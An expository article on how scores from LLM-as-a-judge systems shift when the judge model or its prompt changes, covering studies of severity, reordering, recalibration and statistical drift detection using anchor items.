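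## What happens to the scores when an LLM judge changes?

Replacing an LLM judge with a newer version can shift the average score by more than a tenth of the scale. It can also change which responses score highest, or result in almost every response getting the same score. Developers don't always know about the replacement, because a judge can change while its name stays the same.

### What can change under the same name

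A judge's scores depend on the model's weights, its prompt, its decoding settings (which control how it turns probabilities into words), and the software and hardware that run it. Developers who use an API to reach a judge on a provider's computers control only some of these. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a provider may make to the model, including further training and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision.

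Providers can also alter the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X. A judge's developers can cause the same kind of change by editing the scoring prompt. *Who Drifted* simulates this by rescoring responses with the same model and a harsher prompt.

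A judge's settings can change while its weights stay the same. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes this as one of three changes behind the complaints. The API was unaffected, so only judges running inside the affected products would have changed. Faults in serving software are harder to avoid. InfoQ (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs, in areas such as request routing, intermittently worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

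Chauvin and colleagues measured how often hosted models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. They asked for one token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then compared the average probabilities for successive 24-hour periods and flagged a difference only when it was far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

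They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of tracking. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the changes, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Using an open-weight judge therefore doesn't guarantee stability unless the developer also controls how it runs. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't show what changed or whether it would affect a judge's scores. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the model splits text into tokens.

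### Noise in an unchanged judge

An unchanged judge can also give the same response different scores, partly because of its temperature setting. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate at which repeated verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

An LLM judge's scores still vary somewhat at temperature 0, because providers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked answers to 1,151 questions five times at temperature 0. It gave 89% to 93% of the answers the same mark every time, depending on what reference solution it saw.

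A change in one score is weak evidence of a version change, but a change in the average of many scores is stronger. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had judges score each essay several times on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. The difference between two such scores from an unchanged judge would therefore have a standard deviation of about 61 points. If the judge scored 100 essays twice, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

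### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli's study applied the methods that testing researchers use on human raters, including the many-facet Rasch model, to 12 LLM judges from four companies. It covered 2,377 essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from the ASAP collection. Each judge scored every available essay at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the main data. The scoring calls cost about $460 in total.

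ENEM raters give 0 to 200 points for each of five skills, in steps of 40. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Switching from Llama to Claude would therefore lower an essay's score by about 219 points on average, or more than one step per skill. Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, with these two at 0.50 and 0.53.

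The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays. Each essay had only one score, with no record of who gave it, so it is uncertain how far any judge was from the official standard. The differences between judges don't depend on those scores, and ASAP provides a better human comparison because two trained raters scored each essay. Those raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Because the gap between the highest and lowest averages tends to grow with the number of raters, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the trained raters.

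The prompt affected severity as well. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from lenient to severe, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges' severity by more than three-quarters of a human standard deviation. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 had little effect on severity, moving no judge's average by more than 9 points.

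Sunkavalli also tested whether these differences in severity lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Removing each judge's average severity changed a few positions in the QWK ranking, but no reversal was larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, so it may have missed smaller ones.

Another test measured halo, the tendency for a general impression of an essay to influence the scores for each separate skill. The planned comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained raters. A later check that used the same essays for judges and raters suggested that judges showed less, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo.

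### Five version changes

The panel included five pairs of older and newer judges. The table shows each judge's average distance from the human ENEM scores and its agreement with them. Rounding explains the one-point discrepancies.

| Change of judge | Mean gap from human scores | Shift | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
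| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much more severe in the next. A developer who looked only at correlation would have seen a slight improvement in that second update.

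Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while QWK stayed the same to within 0.02. The results refuted this "silent drift" hypothesis. No pair met the standard for unchanged agreement, and in four of the five, the change in QWK was distinguishable from zero.

Still, QWK isn't a good way to detect a change in the judge. It tends to rise when a judge moves closer to the human average and fall when it moves away. The first four pairs fit this pattern. In the fifth, Llama went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below it, and QWK stayed at 0.38 because the distance was almost the same. In the Opus pair, QWK fell by only about 0.01, a drop few monitoring programs would investigate.

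All the judges ran on one Amazon platform, and some of their names did not refer to a fixed version, so the study can't separate the effect of new weights from that of new serving software. A developer also can't count on keeping an old judge. Claude Sonnet 4 has no English results because it became unavailable to Sunkavalli between the Portuguese and English scoring.

### What averaging repeated calls can fix

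Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces noise but leaves severity unchanged. Suppose a judge is 189 points too severe, and its repeated scores have a standard deviation of 43. If it made no other errors, its typical error would be √(189² + 43²), or about 194 points. Averaging ten scores would reduce this only to √(189² + 43²/10), or about 189.

Noise was a small part of the problem in Sunkavalli's data. Nine of the twelve judges reached the study's target for consistency with a single call, and the other three needed two. Accuracy was harder to achieve. Sunkavalli compared the best judge's error on each of the four sets of ASAP essays with the typical difference between the two trained raters. The judge's error was slightly smaller on one set and larger on the other three, including one where it was 3.54 points, against 1.88 between the raters.

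Other studies also found judges that were consistent without being accurate. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that repeated calls to the same model agreed closely, with kappas from 0.89 to 0.97, and attributed this to stable scoring patterns, "correct or not". In the physics study, a model ranked 60 essays in six separate runs. The rankings had almost no correlation with the human ranking but were far more similar to one another.

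### Three kinds of change

A change in the average score is only one possible effect of a new judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score with the formula

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*).

Here *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of response *x* on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts (they are not the model's own weights), and *b* raises or lowers the total. The function *g* converts the total into a score. A version change can alter any of these, and each kind of change has a different remedy.

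| Change | What changes in the formula | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the scale | *b* | Average moves, ranking stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Reordering | *w* | Some pairs of responses trade places | Rescore old responses, or keep the old judge |
| Loss of discrimination | *g* | Scores bunch on one value | Don't use the new judge |

If the new judge ranks proposals in a different order, converting scores can't undo the change. Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty gets a 6, and so does one with those scores reversed. If the new judge gives soundness three-quarters of the weight, the first proposal gets a 7 and the second a 5. No rule for converting old scores can produce both results, because it has to turn every old 6 into the same new score.

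The three kinds of change also affect training differently. A uniform shift cancels out in the *Olmo 3* recipe. Reordering changes which responses training reinforces. If the judge gives every response the same score, none scores above the average, so the model has nothing to learn from.

### Three updates of open-weight judges

In a pre-registered study, Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are more severe. They used three pairs of open-weight judges, with fixed copies of the weights so that no provider could alter them. The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions. Of these, 48 served as anchor items, including 12 known to be sound and 12 with known flaws.

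In the table, shifts and separation are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchor items. A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchor items | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 more severe | 0.65 more lenient |
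| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 more severe | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation, old with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Rank correlation, new with itself | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The new version of Qwen mostly scored the same way as the old one but on a shifted scale. It was more lenient by about the same amount on the anchor items and the other proposals, and better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. But the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself when it scored them again, so some proposals also changed rank.

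The update to Gemma mainly changed how it ranked the proposals. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations more severe on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the best. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall average moved by only 0.11, which could be chance. Someone tracking only the average would have concluded that the update changed little. The new Gemma also agreed with the human reviewers more than any other judge did, so a change in ranking can accompany an improvement.

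Mistral 3.2 lost most of its ability to distinguish between proposals by score, giving 93% of those outside the anchor set the same one. Its written explanations still differed between proposals, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when turning its assessment into a number, so a developer who read a few of its explanations might not have noticed the problem.

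Changing the temperature did not fix the narrow spread of scores from the new version of Mistral. Rewording the prompt partly fixed it, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 code samples, the new version's scores were not bunched together in this way, although it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. Results for one prompt and one type of material are therefore weak evidence of how the same judge will behave elsewhere.

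Two of the three newer judges were more lenient, so newer judges are not always more severe. Three updates tested by one team can't show how common each kind of change is. An earlier audit by Yang and colleagues, which Zhang and Yang cite, also found that upgrades were not interchangeable.

Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap between versions arose because the new ones knew more about the proposals' subjects. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, but this barely narrowed the gap, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The test doesn't entirely rule out this explanation, because the facts covered only about 5% of the problems human reviewers had identified.

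Another LLM compared the judges' old and new explanations for proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. It found essentially the same assessment in 46% of these cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the remaining cases, the new explanation usually cited different defects. No person checked the comparisons, so these percentages are rough.

### A test before deployment

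Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchor items before using it, which takes about 200 calls. The developer works through three checks in order.

1. The new judge fails if more than half of its scores are the same value, or if the separation between sound and flawed items is below 0.30. The developer should not use it.
2. If the rank correlation between the old and new judges is lower than each judge's correlation with itself on a second pass, the ranking has changed. The developer should rescore the old responses or keep the old judge.
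3. If neither problem occurs but the two judges disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, the scale has shifted. The developer should recalibrate.

The first check needs both of its criteria. Mistral's separation was 0.24, so close to the limit that Mistral would have passed that criterion about half the time with a slightly different set of anchor items. The share of identical scores was a much clearer warning because it was far beyond its limit.

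Around 24 anchor items were enough to classify judges that still discriminated well. The set has to include both sound and flawed items by design. When Zhang and Yang drew eight items at random, 62% of the draws lacked one kind or the other, so they couldn't calculate the separation for those draws.

Because Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data, they tried the test on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations more severe than GPT-5.4 on the anchor items, and the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions. DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, and the two disagreed on 16.7% of decisions. Zhang and Yang concluded that both new judges needed recalibration.

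That conclusion doesn't account for the second check. On the anchor items, the two GPT versions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with each other, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for each version with itself. Read strictly, the rule would require rescoring for both GPT and Qwen, the study's main example of a shifted scale, because any reordering beyond noise fails the check, however small. A developer would do better to decide in advance how much reordering is acceptable.

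The anchor items also underestimated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 220 other proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations more severe, and the two models disagreed on 33% of decisions. For Gemma, the anchor items overestimated the change. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check whenever a result is close to a threshold.

### Can the old scale be restored?

Recalibration converts a judge's scores to another scale, using anchor items with known scores on both scales. Sunkavalli compared three methods of converting judges' scores to the human scale. The simplest adds a constant to correct for the judge's severity.

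Linear equating also corrects the spread. If the standard deviation is 180 for the human scores and 120 for the judge's, an essay 100 points above the judge's average ends up 150 points above the human average. Equipercentile equating matches ranks, so an essay at the judge's 80th percentile gets the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores.

The table shows the typical error, averaged over all judges, on essays not used for the conversion. Sunkavalli added these tests after the pre-registration, so they are exploratory.

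| Method | Anchor essays | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Adjusting the judges' scores with ten anchor essays provided most of the benefit, and using a hundred did not remove the remaining error. Severity accounts for only about 30% of the judges' squared error. The rest comes from disagreement over individual essays, including errors in the human scores, which adding a constant can't correct. Equipercentile equating did worse than the simpler methods because it overfit the anchor essays.

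Recalibration works well for group averages. If a school system had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good groups of students, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse. Recalibrating with 100 anchor essays for each version reduced this false difference to an average of −0.1 points. The error remaining after any single recalibration would usually be within 13 points.

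Decisions about individual essays remained unreliable after recalibration. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adding a constant to its scores reduced the wrong fails to 10% but increased the wrong passes to 16%, so it still misclassified 26% of essays. Similarly, a data filter with a fixed cut-off could keep roughly the right number of samples after recalibration but many of the wrong ones.

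A single constant also works only if the judge is equally severe on good and bad work. On two of the four ASAP sets, the judges were more severe on stronger essays, even after Sunkavalli allowed for regression to the mean. On another set, they were more severe on weaker essays. In these cases, a constant based on average essays would leave scores wrong at both ends of the scale.

Zhang and Yang tried to convert an old judge's scores into a new judge's by fitting a straight line to all 220 proposals in their larger test set. This reduced the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma, a reduction of less than 8% in both cases.

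Zhang and Yang measured the differences twice, and the two measurements correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of Qwen's differences were therefore noise, which no conversion could have predicted. Gemma's were mostly real disagreements about particular proposals, as expected when a judge ranks them in a different order.

Recalibration can do harm if the anchor items are badly chosen. The old Gemma had scored all of its anchor items between 6 and 8, so they provided almost no information about how to convert lower scores. The fitted line was far too steep and made the gap between the two versions' scores much larger on other proposals. Anchor items need to cover the range of scores the judge will give in practice.

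Recalibration can't correct a ranking, because adding a constant or stretching the scale leaves the responses in the same order. It did reduce disagreement on pass-or-fail decisions for the GPT pair, from 33% to 19%. When a judge with fixed weights has changed, a safer way to compare two checkpoints is to have the new judge rescore the old checkpoint's responses. This puts both checkpoints' scores on one scale without conversion, as long as the developers saved the responses.

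### How long do fine-tuned judges stay accurate?

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, when the models it scores improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges they trained for the task. Each judge was given a difficult mathematics problem and two solutions from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. The reference verdicts came from the problems' known answers, so human disagreement did not affect them.

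Singh and colleagues trained three base models with three methods each, making nine judges that had learned only from weaker models' solutions. The weaker models got 17% to 26% of the problems right, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

When Singh and colleagues trained the same nine judges on stronger models' solutions instead, eight of them were more accurate on strong solutions than on weak ones. This suggests that the mismatch between training and use caused much of the loss, though stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

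Training judges on newer solutions improved their accuracy on the stronger models' solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The effect on older solutions was small, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. With one training method, Singh and colleagues also tried updating the old judges with newer solutions instead of training new judges. The updated judges lost less accuracy when moving from weak to strong solutions, 0.4 to 2.9 points instead of 1.6 to 5.5.

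New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on problems absent from their training than on new solutions to familiar problems, by as much as 10.2 points. A second set of questions, from many academic subjects, gave similar results. The study covers only judges that choose between two answers to questions with a known solution.

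Developers who use a fine-tuned judge as a source of rewards face both problems, because the model they are training keeps improving and they may add new prompts during the run. Retraining the judge on recent responses can restore some of the lost accuracy, but the retrained judge is a new version, and its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

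## Can seeded validity papers detect drift in an LLM judge?

Anchor items are the LLM judge's counterpart to validity papers. The judge re-scores them at regular intervals, and its developers track the gap between its scores and the frozen human scores. In simulations, this method reliably detected a real change of model when the judge re-scored enough anchor items often enough.

### Why the gap isolates the judge

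Because the responses and their human scores don't change, any lasting change in the gap between the human scores and the judge's scores comes from the judge. "The judge" here includes everything between the response and the recorded score, such as the prompt, the serving software and the code that reads the score from the model's reply. A change in the gap doesn't show which of these changed.

Developers can detect drift without human labels by comparing the judge's scores on the same papers at two dates. Each paper's human score stays the same, so it cancels out when they compare the gap between the judge's score and the human score at those dates. They need human labels to find out whether the change made the judge more or less accurate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use LLMs to label data, therefore treats human labels on its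 fixed audit set as optional but recommended.

Seeding validity papers is in some ways easier with an LLM judge than with human raters. A person who sees the same essay every week will recognize it, but a judge with fixed weights keeps no memory between calls, so the same 200 anchor items can be used for months. Developers can also have the judge re-score them at any time, or ten times in a row to measure noise. A judge that continues to learn during the run, like Kimi K2's critic, is an exception unless its developers keep the anchor items out of its training data.

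Other parts of the method are harder to apply to an LLM judge. The judge's training data may include published anchor items and even their scores. When the judge scores a model that is still being trained, that model's outputs can also stop resembling the anchors within hours.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A common way to monitor the gap is to average it over the most recent anchor scores and use a z-test to check whether that average differs from the starting value. The developers repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. At the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% with one test to 75% with 27 independent tests.

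In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li ran this rolling test on simulated streams of anchor scores. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. Of the 60 streams in which the judge changed partway through, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) used census data to show that general-purpose drift detectors can have the same problem. One popular detector, the population stability index, compares a histogram of each day's data with a reference histogram. In a month when nothing had changed, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but averaged fewer than one alarm a month with 250. The detector used the same cut-off in both cases, although small batches vary much more by chance.

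Repeated checks can also produce false alarms in human scoring. The testing company Pearson's scoring platform can check a rater's accuracy on the latest few validity papers after each new one. Suppose a program requires at least three correct scores out of the latest five. A rater who is right 80% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing any one check, but a chance of more than 70% of failing at least once over 100 validity papers. A false alarm about a human rater may lead to an unnecessary calibration set, while one about an LLM judge could stop a training run.

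A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects LLM monitoring to the long-established field of change-point detection, whose methods aim to control false alarms while keeping that delay short. Li's method, from this field, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream, however often the developers check for drift.

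### Betting that the judge has changed

Li first converts all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. For an anchor item with human score *h* and judge's score *y*, the gap statistic is

*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1) / 2.

A *g* of 0.5 means the judge agrees with the human score, and a lower value means the judge is more severe. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole anchor set, and the average *g* becomes the baseline *q*. The baseline doesn't have to be 0.5, because a judge that was severe from the start hasn't drifted.

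During monitoring, the judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor item at a fixed interval, such as once every five live items. Each result multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

*e* = 1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*).

The total is like a gambler's money when the gambler bets that the judge has become more severe, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. Suppose *q* is 0.5, *λ* is 0.8 and the human score is 0.75. If the judge gives 0.5, *g* is 0.375 and the total rises by 10%. If the judge gives 0.75, the total stays the same, and if the judge gives 1, it falls by 10%. A second total, with the sign reversed, represents bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each rubric has its own pair of totals.

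The size of each bet depends only on earlier results and is always small enough to keep the total from falling below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler has no advantage. By Ville's inequality (1939), such a total has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever reaching *c*. This limit covers the whole stream, so developers can check the total after every anchor item without increasing the risk of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the same inequality. It checks an LLM's work after each step and raises an alarm at 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm.

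With *R* rubrics there are 2*R* totals, so Li sets the alarm threshold at 2*R*/α. For five rubrics and an α of 0.1, the threshold is 10/0.1 = 100. Each of the ten totals has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 by luck, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%.

The time to an alarm depends on how fast the total grows after the judge changes. For the total to reach 100, its natural logarithm must reach about 4.61. If each anchor item adds 0.04 to the logarithm, the alarm comes after 4.61/0.04, or about 115, anchor items. At one anchor item per five live items, that is about 576 live items. For small shifts, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift half as large would need about 460 anchor items, or 2,300 live items.

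### Did the judge or the system change?

Li uses the anchor items mainly to interpret alarms about live work. In this set-up, a cheap judge scores every live item and a stronger judge scores a random 30% of them. The cheap judge's scores serve as predictions, and the stronger judge's scores correct them on the sampled items. Li keeps running totals, like those for the anchors, of the evidence that quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its usual level.

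The live monitor keeps a separate total for every combination of rubric and topic. With five rubrics and six topics, there are 30 totals and the threshold is 300. Splitting by topic matters because a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality on a single topic.

A strong judge that becomes more severe can also set off the live alarm, even if the system producing the live items hasn't changed. Li therefore combines the two alarms with a guard window, a number of live items during which an anchor alarm can still change the verdict.

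| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No drift |
| Anchor alarm only | Judge |
| Live alarm only | System |
| Both, with the anchor alarm before the live alarm or within the guard window after it | Judge |
| Both, with the anchor alarm after the guard window | System |

Suppose the guard window is 300 items and the live alarm comes at item 600. If an anchor alarm follows at item 850, the verdict is "judge". If it comes at item 950, it falls outside the window and the verdict is "system". A wide window delays diagnosis, since developers here have to wait 300 items before they can attribute a live alarm to the system.

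The rule gives a "judge" verdict whether only the judge has changed or the system has changed too, because a judge that has drifted can't provide reliable evidence about the system. The developers have to restore the old judge or establish a new baseline before they can tell whether the system has changed.

The live monitor detects only falling scores, so it can miss a real decline in quality if the judge becomes more lenient. If quality falls by 0.07 while the judge adds 0.07 to every score, the live average stays the same, and only the anchor items can reveal the problem.

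Live scores are supposed to change during a training run as the model learns, so this live monitor is less useful there. The anchor totals don't depend on the live monitor, so developers can use them alone.

### What the simulations found

Li used two public human-scored collections, one of chatbot responses rated on five rubrics and one of summaries rated on four. Each collection had 1,498 items. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. To test a real version change, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 live items, and the judge changed after item 300. The table shows how many of 60 streams triggered an anchor alarm.

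| Anchor items | Frequency | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 live items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 1 per 8 live items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 1 per 5 live items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The number of anchor items and their frequency rose together, so the results can't separate the two effects. Frequency probably mattered more, because the sparsest schedule allowed only 45 anchor scores after the change, compared with 180 for the densest. With the densest schedule, the typical alarm on chatbot responses came 498 live items after the change, or about 100 anchor scores. The 60 detections probably include two alarms from before the change, because Li gives a detection rate of 97% when comparing methods.

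That comparison included the Page–Hinkley test, a classical change detector. Li tuned its threshold on 60 drift-free streams, and the test kept false alarms to 8% or less. But it detected the version change in only 8% of the streams of chatbot responses and 40% of the streams of summaries. Li's anchor totals gave false alarms on 3% of drift-free streams and needed no tuning.

The harder test of attribution used the same Gemini model with a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when undecided between two. Average scores fell on most rubrics, by as much as 0.15 for chatbot responses. In half of the 120 streams, the live items also got worse. With 200 anchor items and a guard window of 300, the rule correctly returned "judge" in 110 streams and wrongly attributed the change to the system in the other 10. With a guard window of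 50, it made that error in 29 streams. On summaries, where scores fell by up to 0.23, the larger shift set off the anchor alarm sooner, and the rule made no errors with the wider window.

Using too few anchor items can be worse than missing drift, because a change in the judge may be attributed to the system. Li also artificially lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25 and used only 50 anchor items, one per 20 live items, with a guard window of 50. The live alarm came about 300 items before the anchor alarm. In 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed, the rule attributed the change to the system, which in practice could lead developers to undo a harmless update. With 200 anchor items, one per five live items, the rule never made this error.

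Closer monitoring of live work can make this worse. With the stricter prompt and a guard window of 50, increasing the share of live items scored by the strong judge from 10% to 30% raised the share of wrong verdicts from 7% to 33%. The extra scores made the live alarm faster but didn't speed up the anchor alarm. Developers who expand live monitoring therefore have to expand anchor scoring too, or widen the guard window.

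The full set-up cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every live item. The cheap judge accounted for about 0.125, the live sample for 0.30 and the anchor items for 0.20. At Li's prices, the total is about $1,000 per million live items instead of $1,560, including $312 for anchor scoring. Human labels cost extra. A cheaper version, at 0.21 on the same scale, missed most declines in quality.

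If a judge already scores every response to provide a reward, adding one anchor item per five responses would increase the number of judge calls by 20%. A busy pipeline needs a much smaller share of anchor items. At 100,000 responses a day, one per 100 gives 1,000 anchor scores, far more than the 115 in the example above.

Li simulated all the streams from stored scores. The 60 streams in each test are different random draws from the same data, so the study covers only one version change and one prompt change. Re-scoring an anchor item always returned the same stored score, whereas a real judge's scores vary between calls. With a noisy judge, a single round of scoring gives a slightly wrong baseline, and that error could eventually build up in the totals and look like drift. Scoring each anchor item several times at the start would reduce this risk.

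The judge also changed early in every stream. The size of each bet depends on the average of past gaps, so a change after months of stable scores would probably take longer to detect. Developers could restart the totals every month, but each restart adds a chance of up to α of a false alarm.

### How many items does a planned update need?

When developers know that a judge is about to change, they can compare the two versions once, so they don't need to correct for repeated testing. Sunkavalli tried this on the five version changes in the essay study, using a paired t-test to compare the scores both versions gave the same essays. Because the test compares the two scores for each essay, differences in quality between essays don't add noise.

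With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, which ranged from 45 to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays, which gave a 99% chance of detection. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%. Sunkavalli added this analysis after the pre-registration and simulated the monitors by resampling existing scores.

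The number of essays depends on how evenly the new version shifts them. For a 90% chance of detection, a standard approximation is

number of essays ≈ 10.5 × (SD of the changes / average change)².

In Sunkavalli's data, the standard deviation of the changes ranged from 47 to 104 points. With a standard deviation of 47, detecting a 45-point shift takes about 12 essays, and detecting a 19-point shift takes about 64. With a standard deviation of 104, the same shifts take about 56 and 315 essays. Developers therefore have to decide in advance on the smallest shift that would matter.

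Tracking QWK instead is less efficient. At the same false-alarm rate, a QWK monitor had a 77% chance of detecting the largest shift (133 points) with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50.

Checking for drift on a schedule means repeating the test, so false alarms add up. A weekly t-test at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year. Testing at the 0.1% level would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but would roughly double the number of essays needed to detect the same drift.

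Developers who use a hosted judge can't rely on providers' announcements to know when to check for changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Sunkavalli therefore had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection. This check revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable.

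*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes an even cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. At temperature 0, a model gives most prompts the same first token every time, and a small change to the model usually doesn't alter it. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one appears. The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only the model's output. Developers can use it to decide when to re-score the anchor items, but it doesn't show whether the judge's severity has changed.

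### Choosing anchor items

A random sample of live work may contain too few bad responses to show that a judge has stopped catching them. The benchmark in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* started with about 900 human-labelled explanations. About 54% of them were failures, a far higher share than in live work. Experts wrote some of the examples, and an LLM generated others close to the border between passing and failing.

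A small change in the judge is most likely to alter the scores of borderline items, so *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends including them. But a set of only borderline items would not show whether the judge still recognizes clearly good and clearly bad work.

A set chosen this way doesn't represent the mix of live work, so its average gap can mislead. Zhang and Yang found one judge whose shift looked larger on the anchor items than on the full pool. Developers can calculate the gap separately for weak, average and strong responses, then weight each gap by that group's share of live work. They also shouldn't use the same earlier scores from the judge both to choose items and as the baseline, because regression to the mean could look like drift, as it can in trend scoring.

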